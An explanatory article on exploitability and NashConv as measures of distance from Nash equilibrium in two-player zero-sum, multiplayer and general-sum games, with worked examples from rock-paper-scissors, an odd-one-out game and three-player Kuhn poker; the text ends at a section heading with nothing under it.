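# Exploitability metrics for multiplayer and general-sum games

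## How does exploitability work when two players' payoffs sum to zero?

In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is the gap between the best result its player could have guaranteed and the result it gets against an opponent who knows the strategy and plays the best reply. Researchers use it mainly to evaluate computer programs for poker and other games with hidden information. The measure comes from two-player games in which one side wins exactly what the other loses. But poker usually has more than two players, and in most dealings outside games, both sides can gain or both can lose. For such cases, researchers have proposed several metrics that try to preserve some part of the two-player measure. One is NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

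### Rock-paper-scissors

A game, in the technical sense, consists of a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Rock-paper-scissors will do as an example. Two players choose at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. The winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and a tie pays nothing. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

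| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player receives the same number with the opposite sign, so the payoffs always sum to zero and the game is zero-sum.

A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. It can be pure, such as "always rock", or mixed, meaning that it assigns probabilities to actions, such as "rock half the time, otherwise paper". A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player, and a player's expected payoff under a profile is their average payoff over all combinations of actions, weighted by probability. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) defines two further terms for any game in which each player makes a single choice. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff when all the other players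 keep their strategies fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player is playing a best response, so no player gains by switching alone.

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, since at least one player can always do better by switching. In equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Against that strategy, rock, paper and scissors all earn 0 on average, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

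### The minimax theorem

In *Two Player Zero Sum Games*, Kandasamy asks whether it is better to go first or second. If the row player must announce an action before the column player moves, the row player loses 1 every time, as would anyone who went first. If the row player instead announces a mixed strategy, only the probabilities are revealed, not the result of the draw. Playing each action with probability one third then guarantees an average of 0, and going second brings no advantage.

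John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same is true of every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Write u(x, y) for player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses the mixed strategy x and player 2 uses y. Player 2's payoff is then −u(x, y). The minimax theorem is the statement that

max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ] = v.

The left-hand side is the highest average payoff that player 1 can guarantee whatever player 2 does. The right-hand side is the lowest average payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. The left side clearly cannot exceed the right. Less obviously, the two are equal, and the common number v is called the value of the game. A strategy is optimal if it guarantees its player that value. *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) derives the equality in a few lines from Nash's later theorem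 that every finite game has an equilibrium, and shows that the equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are exactly the pairs of optimal strategies.

The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, because the two players are in the same position. Other games favour one side. In Kandasamy's example, player 1 chooses between A and B, and player 2 between C and D. Player 1 receives 0 for A against C, 2 for A against D, 5 for B against C, and 1 for B against D. By playing A two thirds of the time, player 1 earns 5/3 on average against either reply. Player 2 can hold player 1 to that average by playing C one sixth of the time. So v = 5/3, which is player 2's average loss per game when both play optimally.

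### One number with three meanings

The exploitability of a strategy is the payoff an opponent earns with a best response to it, minus the game's value to that opponent. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) defines it from the side of the player using the strategy, as the game's value to that player minus what the strategy earns against a best response. The two definitions give the same number because the payoffs sum to zero.

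Take a player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The opponent has three pure replies:

- Rock ties against rock, loses to paper a quarter of the time and beats scissors a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.
- Paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time: 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.
- Scissors loses to rock half the time and beats paper a quarter of the time: −1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4.

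A mixture of these replies earns an average of their payoffs, so no mixture does better than the best of the three. The best response is to play paper every time, which earns 1/4. The value of the game is 0, so the exploitability of the strategy is 1/4.

If both players use this rock-heavy strategy, each earns 0 on average, and either would gain 1/4 if only that player switched to paper. So 1/4 is the incentive to deviate. It is also the other player's worst-case loss, because one player's gain is the other's loss and no reply earns more than paper. Exploitability tests whether a strategy is optimal, too. No strategy guarantees more than the value, so exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the strategy guarantees the value.

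The three coincide because the opponent's payoff is −u(x, y). A best response is defined as the reply that maximizes the opponent's own payoff, regardless of whether it harms the other player. But maximizing −u(x, y) is the same as minimizing u(x, y), so a greedy opponent and a malicious one choose the same reply.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Zero Sum Games*, use the same substitution to prove that equilibrium strategies are optimal. If (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium, player 2 cannot gain by switching from y\* to another reply to x\*. Player 1's payoff is the negative of player 2's, so player 1 cannot lose from such a switch, and x\* therefore guarantees player 1 at least the equilibrium payoff. No other strategy can guarantee player 1 more, because none earns more against y\*.

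One qualification is needed about the incentive to deviate. When both players used the rock-heavy strategy, each player's gain from switching equalled the other's exploitability, but this was a convenience of the example. In general only the totals agree. Add up the two players' gains from switching:

[ max over x′ of u(x′, y) − u(x, y) ] + [ u(x, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′) ].

When the two players' gains are added, the current payoff u(x, y) appears once with each sign and cancels, leaving the exploitability of x plus the exploitability of y. In Kandasamy's game, if player 1 always plays B and player 2 always plays C, player 1 receives 5 and has nothing to gain, while player 2 can gain 4 by cutting the loss from 5 to 1. The exploitabilities are 2/3 for always playing B and 10/3 for always playing C. These also sum to 4, though neither matches an individual gain. Many programs report half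 of this sum as the exploitability of the whole profile, as does *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a widely used software library for research on games.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can also compute their equilibrium strategies separately, and the resulting pair will still be an equilibrium. Suppose a game has two equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′), and player 1 plays x from the first while player 2 plays y′ from the second. The strategy x guarantees player 1 at least v, and y′ holds player 1 to at most v, so player 1 receives exactly v and neither player can do better by switching strategies. A programmer can therefore compute one equilibrium and use it against any opponent without knowing which one the opponent computed.

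A strategy with zero exploitability does not necessarily win much. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each action a third of the time breaks even on average against every opponent, even one who always plays rock. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the six-player poker program Pluribus, point out that in more complicated games opponents make mistakes that cost them money against an equilibrium strategy. A player who wants to win more has to give up some protection. Always playing paper wins an average of 1/4 per game against the rock-heavy player, but its exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game.

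### Hidden information, self-play and CFR

Most games that researchers care about take more than one move, and a game tree represents them. Each branching point is a situation in which a player, or chance, makes a move, and each path through the tree ends in payoffs. Information sets represent hidden information by grouping the situations that a player cannot tell apart. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate this with a turn-based version of rock-paper-scissors. The first player writes an action on paper and lays it face down, and then the second player does the same. The second player could be in any of three situations, but they all belong to one information set, so the player must act with the same probabilities in all three. In poker, an information set contains every deal that is consistent with the player's own cards and the betting so far. A strategy assigns probabilities to the available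 actions at each information set, and the definitions of best response, equilibrium and exploitability stay the same.

A common way to find a good strategy in such a tree is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists successes ranging from AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go, to Ataraxos, which plays the hidden-information board game Stratego far above human level. But an agent that learns only to beat its latest copy will cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, with an exploitability of 1 at every step. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suggest that concern about this failure is overstated. They computed exact exploitability over 7,000 training runs in five games with millions of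 information sets each. Well-tuned general-purpose learning methods, which keep some randomness in the strategy and limit the size of each update, did at least as well in self-play as four methods designed specifically for such games. Rudolph and colleagues caution that five games, four of them rather similar, do not settle the question.

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is a form of self-play based on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned with another action, given what the opponent did. Neller and Lanctot give an example in which a player chooses rock, meets paper and loses 1. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. The player now chooses in proportion to these regrets, playing paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the player then chooses scissors and meets rock, the regret for rock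 rises by 1 and the regret for paper by 2. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are now 1, 3 and 2, so the next choice has probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced CFR in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR keeps such totals for every action at every information set. It weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent's actions would lead to that information set if the player were trying to reach it, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so a program can reduce each of them independently.

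The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games follows from the cancellation seen earlier. Over many rounds, player 1's average regret is what the best single strategy would have earned against player 2's past play, minus what player 1 did earn. Player 2's average regret has the same form. When the two regrets are added, the amounts the players did earn cancel because they sum to zero, which leaves the exploitability of player 1's average strategy plus that of player 2's. If both regrets are below ε, the average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) also gives this rate. Li and Huang (2026) note in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* that the strategies of individual rounds can keep cycling while their average converges. Brown and Sandholm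 explain that in finite games other than two-player zero-sum games, average regret still goes to zero, but the average strategies are not guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium.

Computing a strategy's exploitability can be as hard as finding the strategy. Zinkevich and colleagues ran CFR on a simplified version of two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, and reached an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. (A player who folds every hand loses 750.) But that figure applies only within the simplified game, and an opponent in real poker isn't bound by the simplifications. The full game has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, and Johanson and colleagues estimated that an ordinary best-response calculation would take ten years at three billion states per second. They made the calculation practical by traversing the much smaller tree of publicly visible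 events and handling all the private hands at each point together. They also didn't need to know the value of the game, because if the players swap seats after every hand, the value of a pair of hands is zero and exploitability is the average of what best responses earn from the two seats. The computer program Cepheus later brought exploitability in the full game below one thousandth of a big blind per game, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which is close enough to zero for researchers to call the game essentially solved.

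In at least one form of poker that people play, a program's worst-case loss is known to be almost zero. The arguments behind this result require exactly two players, with each player's gain equal to the other's loss, so they don't carry over to games with more players or with payoffs that don't sum to zero.

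## What does NashConv add up, and how should the number be read?

NashConv starts from what each player could gain by switching strategy alone. Write σ for a strategy profile, σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i, and uᵢ(σ) for player i's expected payoff. Player i's best-response gain is

gᵢ(σ) = [ max over τ of uᵢ(τ, σ₋ᵢ) ] − uᵢ(σ),

where τ ranges over all of player i's strategies. The gain is never negative, since a player can always keep the current strategy. NashConv is the total over all n players:

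NashConv(σ) = g₁(σ) + g₂(σ) + … + gₙ(σ).

NashConv adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. These gains are never negative, so NashConv is zero at the Nash equilibria and positive everywhere else. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is the sum of the two strategies' exploitabilities. Anyone who can compute best responses can also apply it to games that have more players or aren't zero-sum, such as six-player poker or a negotiation.

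### The odd-one-out game

Three players each choose heads (H) or tails (T). If one player differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. If all three agree, nobody pays. The payoffs sum to zero in every case.

Suppose player 1 chooses T and the others choose H, giving the profile (T, H, H). Player 1 receives −2 and the others receive 1 each. Switching to H would raise player 1's payoff from −2 to 0, a gain of 2. If player 2 switched to T, player 3 would become the odd one out and player 2 would still receive 1, a gain of 0. The same is true for player 3, with the roles reversed. The gains are 2, 0 and 0, so NashConv is 2.

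At (H, H, H), any player who switches loses 2, so all three gains are zero and the profile is an equilibrium. The same is true of (T, T, T). It is also an equilibrium for everyone to toss a fair coin. Against two coin-tossers, a player who chooses H loses 2 with probability 1/4, breaks even with probability 1/4 and earns 1 with probability 1/2, for an average of 0. Choosing T gives the same average, so no player can gain by changing strategy.

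If every player chooses H with probability 3/4, each player's average payoff is 0 by symmetry. A player who switches to always choosing H loses 2 with probability 1/16 and earns 1 with probability 6/16, for an average of 1/4. Always choosing T would average −3/4. Each player can therefore gain at most 1/4, and the three gains add up to a NashConv of 3/4.

NashConv adds up what each player could gain if the others kept their strategies. The three players could not gain that 3/4 together. If they all switched to H at once, each would receive 0, as before. In a zero-sum game no joint change can raise the total payoff, yet NashConv is positive at every profile that isn't an equilibrium. It also leaves out how much two players could lower the third's payoff by changing strategies together.

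### Where the measure comes from

The idea is much older than computer poker. In a 1955 note on games with continuous strategies, the mathematicians Hukukane Nikaidô and Kazuo Isoda worked with a function of two profiles, x and y:

φ(x, y) = the sum over players of [ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x) ].

x is the profile in use, and y lists one alternative strategy for each player. The function adds up what each player would gain by switching to their alternative while the others keep their strategies in x. With x = (T, H, H) and y = (H, H, H), it equals 2.

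NashConv is the maximum of φ(x, y) over y for a given x, as Martin and Sandholm (2023) point out in *ApproxED*. Each player's alternative can be chosen separately because player i's term contains yᵢ but none of the other alternatives. The best yᵢ is therefore a best response to x₋ᵢ. Goktas and Greenwald (2022) prove this step in *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* and call the maximum the Nikaido-Isoda potential.

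The name NashConv comes from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), which used it to evaluate strategies learned for two- and three-player Leduc poker. The paper described NashConv as a value "that can be interpreted as a distance from a Nash equilibrium". That interpretation needs some care, because a profile can have a tiny NashConv and still be very different from every equilibrium.

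### Sum, mean or maximum?

Researchers combine the players' gains in different ways. NashConv is their sum. Some papers divide it by the number of players, which gives the mean. Others report the largest gain, the best-response gap, which is the smallest ε for which the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium. In the odd-one-out game the three give these values:

| Profile | Gains | Sum (NashConv) | Mean | Maximum (best-response gap) |
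|---|---|---|---|---|
| (H, H, H) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (T, H, H) | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Everyone plays H with probability 3/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

By the maximum, (T, H, H) is eight times as bad as the mixed profile in the last row. By the sum it is less than three times as bad. In any game with n players,

best-response gap ≤ NashConv ≤ n × best-response gap.

The first inequality holds because the largest gain is one of the terms in the sum, and the second because no term exceeds the largest. Neither inequality can be tightened. At (T, H, H) only one player can gain, so the sum equals the maximum. In the mixed profile all three players could gain the same amount, so the sum is three times the maximum.

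Researchers confusingly use the word "exploitability" for all of these quantities. Martin and Sandholm use it for the sum, as do Goktas and Greenwald. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses it for the mean, as Lanctot and colleagues do for two-player games in OpenSpiel. Ganzfried (2026) uses it for the maximum in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*.

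Suppose a paper reports an exploitability of 0.3 for a three-player game. If the figure is a maximum, the largest gain any player can get by deviating alone is 0.3, so 0.3 is the smallest ε for which the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium. If it is a sum, the largest gain is between 0.1 and 0.3, and if it is a mean, between 0.3 and 0.9. Without the paper's definition, the reader knows only that the largest gain is between 0.1 and 0.9.

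Definitions of exploitability also vary for two-player games. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) defines it as the full sum, which is twice the OpenSpiel figure. It also defines an ε-Nash equilibrium as a profile whose sum is at most ε, a stricter test than the usual one. Ganzfried uses the larger of the two strategies' exploitabilities for two-player zero-sum games and the largest gain for games with more players. These are different quantities even for two players. In Kandasamy's game, the larger exploitability was 10/3 and the larger gain was 4.

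When Walton and Lisy (2021) tried to reproduce published results in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, they found that some of the original papers reported exploitability and others NashConv, and that poker results were sometimes given in thousandths of a big blind per hand. They used one definition for all of their own measurements.

The choice can also determine whether a change to a strategy looks harmful. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026), which bounds how far a poker program's recalculations during play can raise the best-response gap, gives a two-player zero-sum example. The first player can stop and win 1 from the second player, or continue and let the second player choose between a draw and winning 1 from the first.

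When the first player continues and the second chooses the draw, both receive 0. The first player could gain 1 by stopping, and the second could gain 1 by taking the money, so NashConv is 2 and the largest gain is 1. If the second player switches to taking the money, that player has nothing left to gain, but the first player now loses 1 and could win 1 by stopping, a gain of 2. NashConv is still 2, but the largest gain has risen from 1 to 2.

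Li and Huang have a good reason to use the maximum, since they want a guarantee that covers every player, but the flat sum isn't a mistake. The first player can always stop, so the second player can guarantee no more than −1. Both of the second player's strategies guarantee exactly that, so their exploitability is 0. The first player's strategy of continuing has an exploitability of 2, since it can lose 1 where stopping wins 1. The switch therefore made neither player's strategy more exploitable. It shifted the incentive to deviate, which had been split between the two players, entirely to one of them.

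### Units

Adding gains assumes that a unit of payoff to one player is comparable with a unit to another. This is reasonable in poker, since everyone plays for the same chips. In a negotiation, the payoffs may be scores that represent each party's preferences, and the scale of such scores is arbitrary.

Multiplying player 1's payoffs by 10 in the odd-one-out game doesn't change player 1's preferences or best responses, or the game's equilibria. But when everyone plays H with probability 3/4, the gains become 2.5, 0.25 and 0.25. This raises NashConv from 0.75 to 3 and the maximum gain from 0.25 to 2.5. An algorithm that tries to lower the sum would give player 1's gain ten times as much weight as before.

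A raw NashConv of 0.01 means little without knowing whether players can win or lose a hundredth of a chip or a thousand chips. One remedy is to divide each player's payoffs by the difference between that player's best and worst payoffs. In the original game, payoffs run from −2 to 1, a range of 3, so player 1's gain of 2 at (T, H, H) becomes 2/3.

### A small gap does not mean a nearby equilibrium

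Suppose a player has two actions, with payoffs of 1 and 0.999999 whatever the other players do. A player who always chooses the second action could gain only 0.000001 by switching. But in every equilibrium this player always chooses the first action, so the probability of that action is off by 1, the largest possible error. If the other players' payoffs depend on this player's action, those payoffs may also differ greatly from their equilibrium values.

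In this example, requiring a gain well below a millionth solves the problem. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) prove in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* that a similar approach works for every two-player game. For any chosen distance, there is an ε small enough that every ε-Nash equilibrium is within that distance of an exact equilibrium. The number of digits needed to write this ε grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the precision required.

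With three players this fails. Etessami and Yannakakis show that a three-player game can have a single equilibrium and also a profile at a distance of almost 1 from it in which nobody can gain more than

ε = 1 / 2^(2^(n^c)),

where n measures the size of the game and c is a constant. The exponent is itself exponential, so these numbers become small extremely fast. They can arise because a player's payoff in a three-player game depends on the product of the other two players' probabilities, which allows a game to encode long chains of multiplication. Squaring 1/2 only ten times gives 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is less than 10⁻³⁰⁸. No experiment measures gains to anything like that precision.

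With three players, finding a profile close to an exact equilibrium is much harder than finding one with small gains. All the equilibria of a three-player game may involve irrational probabilities, even when every payoff is a whole number, so a computer can at best approximate them. Etessami and Yannakakis consider games with a single equilibrium, in which some strategy has a probability either very close to 0 or very close to 1. Deciding which is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether the square roots of a list of whole numbers add up to no more than a given number. Computer scientists have tried since the 1970s, without success, to show that this problem is even in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

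Etessami and Yannakakis compare an ε-Nash equilibrium to a physical system that is only slightly off balance but may be far from its resting point. Small gains from deviating mean that the players have little reason to change their strategies. But a NashConv of 0.001 is not evidence that they are playing as they would in an exact equilibrium.

### Checking a profile and finding one

Computing NashConv requires finding a best response for each player while holding the other players' strategies fixed. Lanctot and colleagues observed in 2017 that this turns the game into a single-agent decision problem, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the best response. When the game tree is small enough to store, Ganzfried computes the best response exactly with a linear program.

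Some games are still too large for an exact calculation. *Approximate exploitability* notes that the calculation must cover the entire game tree, and that two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. A game can also be too large because it has many players, even if each moves only once. With 100 players and two actions each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of actions, too many for any computer to store a table of payoffs. A short program may still be able to compute the payoffs for any one combination. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) points out that finding an exact best response in such games is PP-hard, which makes it at least as hard as deciding whether more than half of an exponentially long list of cases meet some condition. Researchers can instead train an agent to search for a good response. The agent's gain is only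 a lower bound on the true best-response gain, because a better response may exist.

Finding an equilibrium is harder than checking one. Nash proved that an equilibrium exists, but his proof gives no efficient way to compute it. Computer scientists describe this difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD, which *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) explains through a problem called End of the Line. The problem can be described as an enormous network of one-way streets in which each junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out, so the streets form separate lines and loops. Given the start of one line, the task is to find the end of a line or the start of another. A solution must exist, since the line has to stop somewhere. A short program gives the neighbours of any junction, but the line may pass through exponentially many junctions, and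 nobody knows a general shortcut.

PPAD is a class of problems that lies between those computers can solve efficiently and those whose solutions they can check efficiently. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also solve every problem in PPAD efficiently, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Most researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems have no efficient solution, but no one has proved this. Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game with arbitrary payoffs is PPAD-complete. According to Etessami and Yannakakis, so is finding an ε-Nash equilibrium for any number of players when ε is part of the input.

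With three players, equilibria are no easier to find when the payoffs sum to zero. Adding a third player who has no choices, and whose payoff is minus the total of the other two, makes any two-player game zero-sum without changing its equilibria. A fast method for solving three-player zero-sum games would therefore solve every two-player game, including the hard ones.

Accepting a rougher approximation doesn't always make an equilibrium easy to compute. *The Search-and-Mix Paradigm in Approximate Nash Equilibrium Algorithms* (2023) recounts progress on two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, where any strategies achieve ε = 1. Kontogiannis, Panagopoulou and Spirakis found an efficient algorithm with ε = 3/4, and a later method reached 0.38. But Aviad Rubinstein proved, under a plausible assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ε below some constant. These results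 concern the worst case, and particular games may be much easier.

### Minimizing the gap directly

The lowest possible NashConv is zero, and every finite game has a profile that reaches it. One can therefore look for an equilibrium by starting from any profile and repeatedly adjusting the strategies to lower NashConv. Unlike in most optimization problems, the minimum is known in advance, so a programmer can tell when the search has got stuck above it.

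Whether this works depends on the shape of NashConv. The easiest case is a convex function, whose value at a mixture of two profiles never exceeds the same mixture of their values. Downhill steps then cannot get trapped at a local minimum above the lowest value. *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (2024) proves that NashConv is convex in two-player games with a finite number of actions and a constant total payoff. It is also convex in constant-sum polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game against every other player, uses the same strategy in all of them and adds up the results.

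NashConv is convex in constant-sum polymatrix games. When the total payoff is constant, NashConv equals the sum of the players' best-response payoffs minus that constant. In a polymatrix game, the payoff to any fixed reply is a weighted sum of the other players' probabilities. A best-response payoff is the maximum of several such sums, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. Adding these convex payoffs and subtracting a constant gives another convex function.

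The odd-one-out game has a constant total payoff, but its payoffs involve products of the other players' probabilities, and convexity fails. When everyone tosses a fair coin, NashConv is 0. When everyone always plays H, it is 0 again. Halfway between the two, everyone plays H with probability 3/4 and NashConv is 3/4. That midpoint is also a stationary point, meaning that the slope is zero in every direction. Ordinary gradient descent, which follows the slope downhill, would stay there if it started there, although nobody is playing a best response. (A small push of all three probabilities in the same direction would be enough to get it moving.)

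Goktas and Greenwald minimize NashConv using the Nikaido-Isoda function φ(x, y), the sum of what each player would gain by switching alone from its strategy in profile x to its alternative in y. Their first algorithm adjusts y to increase this sum and x to decrease it. If φ is convex in x and concave in y, the algorithm brings NashConv below ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. This condition holds in two-player zero-sum games, games in which every pair of players has a zero-sum interaction, and the Cournot model of competition, in which firms choose how much to produce.

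For a much wider class of games, the second algorithm reaches a stationary point of a smoothed version of the measure. This is a weaker result because NashConv may be well above zero there, but its value is still an upper bound on what any one player could gain by changing strategy.

Both algorithms have to search for good deviations as the profile changes, and the best deviation can change abruptly. In the odd-one-out game, a player's best response jumps from T to H as soon as the other two players' probabilities of H add up to more than 1. An algorithm that keeps a single candidate response has to relearn it after every jump. Martin and Sandholm avoid this with two methods. One trains a neural network that takes the whole profile as input and predicts a best response for each player, so it can output different responses for different profiles. The other keeps ten candidate responses per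 player and uses whichever currently does best.

Both new methods were tested on games where simpler algorithms fail. In Shapley's game, two players choose among three actions. Player 1 wants to match player 2, while player 2 wants to choose the action one step ahead of player 1's. Fictitious play, in which each player keeps choosing a best response to the average of the other's past play, cycles forever in this game. The two new methods converged in both Shapley's game and a three-player version of matching pennies, while all the earlier gradient methods in the comparison diverged. The new methods also converged fastest in three-player Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one card and there is one round of betting.

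Martin and Sandholm compared their methods only with others that can handle a continuous range of actions, which excluded CFR, and they offer no general proof of convergence. Their methods also minimize an approximation of NashConv, which is lower than the actual value if the learned responses are weaker than true best responses.

Another approach is to minimize an upper bound. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses the fact that a player who mixes over all actions in equilibrium must earn the same from each. Subtracting the average payoff over the actions from each action's payoff gives a vector. If its length is d, the player's gain is at most √2 × d.

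When everyone in the odd-one-out game tosses a coin, both actions have a payoff of 0, so the bound is 0, which equals the true gain. At (H, H, H), H gives 0 and T gives −2. Subtracting the average leaves 1 and −1, a vector of length √2, so the bound is 2 although the true gain is 0. The bound is too high because the formula in effect counts a gain from choosing H more often, when the probability of H is already 1. An algorithm that relied on this bound alone would avoid this equilibrium.

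Ganzfried applies gap minimization to larger versions of three-player Kuhn poker. An exact method solved the four-card game in 1.1 seconds but had not solved the five-card game after eight hours. Ganzfried's algorithm, projected exploitability descent, first computes an exact best response for each player. Holding these responses fixed, it finds the small change in the strategies that would most quickly reduce the players' total gain from switching to them. It makes that change, then moves to the nearest valid set of strategies, since the change may have produced probabilities that are negative or don't add up correctly. Then it computes new best responses and repeats.

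The algorithm minimizes the sum of the gains, although Ganzfried judges the results by the maximum. The maximum depends on one player at a time, and which player that is can change abruptly, so it is a less reliable guide to the next step. In the five-card game, 20,000 iterations of minimizing the sum left a largest gain of 0.0016, while minimizing the maximum directly left 0.0236. The sum can therefore be the better quantity to minimize even for someone who only cares about the maximum.

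The new algorithm had mixed results against older ones. In the five-card game, CFR did extremely well for several hundred iterations and then got much worse. Fictitious play improved quickly but kept fluctuating, while the new algorithm improved slowly and steadily, finishing about level with fictitious play on the maximum and well ahead on the sum. In the six-card game, both older algorithms beat the new one throughout on both measures, although neither is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium with three players.

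Ganzfried got the best results by running fictitious play for 1,000 iterations and then using the new algorithm to refine the best profile it had found. Both the sum and the maximum of the players' possible gains fell well below 0.0001. Because the best responses are exact, no player could gain more than that by switching strategies alone, but we don't know how close the strategies are to an exact equilibrium.

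## Does an equilibrium strategy still protect a player when there are more than two?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the value of the game, whichever equilibrium the opponent computed. In other games, a player using an equilibrium strategy can do badly even when everyone else is using one too.

An equilibrium strategy can fail to protect a player even in a two-player game, if the game isn't zero-sum. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, describe a coordination game in which each player chooses a or b. Both receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. Both choosing a is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing b.

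Suppose two programmers each train a pair of agents by self-play, and one pair learns to play a while the other learns to play b. Every agent scores 1 in training, and none could gain by switching alone. But if an agent from one pair meets an agent from the other, both score 0. Either could now gain 1 by switching alone, so NashConv is 2, although each strategy comes from a profile with a NashConv of 0. NashConv is computed for a whole profile, but a programmer who enters an agent in a game chooses only one of the profile's strategies.

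Equilibria are interchangeable if players can take their strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. This is true of two-player zero-sum games but not of the coordination game. Tossing a coin is still a safe equilibrium strategy in the coordination game, because it averages 1/2 whatever the other player does. However, that is only half the payoff from agreeing.

With three players, equilibria can fail to be interchangeable even if the payoffs sum to zero. In the odd-one-out game, if player 1 learned the all-tails equilibrium and the others learned the all-heads one, player 1 pays out 2 chips every round. (Brown and Sandholm use a different example, the Lemonade Stand Game, to explain why Pluribus came without a guarantee.)

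### Three-player Kuhn poker

The same problem arises in three-player Kuhn poker, a small game that Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) analysed by hand in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*. The deck has four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts one chip into the pot and gets one card. The players then take turns to check, which adds nothing to the pot, or bet one chip. Once somebody has bet, each of the others must either call by adding a chip or fold and give up the pot. Nobody can raise. The highest card among the players who haven't folded wins.

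A strategy profile for this game consists of 48 probabilities, since each of the three players can hold any one of four cards in each of four betting situations. Twenty-one are easy to settle. For example, a player with the 4 should always call a bet, and a player with the 1 never should. To find the rest, Szafron and colleagues ran a version of CFR with different random seeds and looked for a pattern in the solutions. They then proved that a family of profiles are equilibria, but left open whether there are others.

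The payoffs across this family depend on a single number, β, which player 2 controls. After player 1 checks, player 2 can bluff by betting with the 1 or the 2, and β is the larger of the two bluffing probabilities. It can be anything from 0 to 1/4. With κ = 1/24, the probability of any particular deal, the average payoffs in chips per hand are:

| | Payoff | β = 0 | β = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | −κ(1/2 + β) | −1/48 | −1/32 |
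| **Player 2** | −κ/2 | −1/48 | −1/48 |
| **Player 3** | κ(1 + β) | 1/24 | 5/96 |

Player 2 can raise β from 0 to 1/4, adjusting some of its other probabilities to match, while players 1 and 3 keep their strategies. This moves 1/96 of a chip per hand from player 1 to player 3 and leaves player 2's payoff unchanged. Every profile along the way is an equilibrium, so NashConv stays at zero.

The extra loss is only a ninety-sixth of a chip, but it increases player 1's losses by half. No change of strategy would help player 1, which is why NashConv doesn't measure the loss. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

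Such transfers of profit are not peculiar to one pot size. Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, solved a smaller version of the game in which only player 3 may bet, and found that with any pot above about 6.77 chips, player 1 can transfer profit from player 2 to player 3 without reducing their own. It is unclear how much of the family exists at other pot sizes, though, because Billingham also points to numerical evidence that the equilibria change character at exactly the pot size used here, three chips.

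### Mixing strategies from different equilibria

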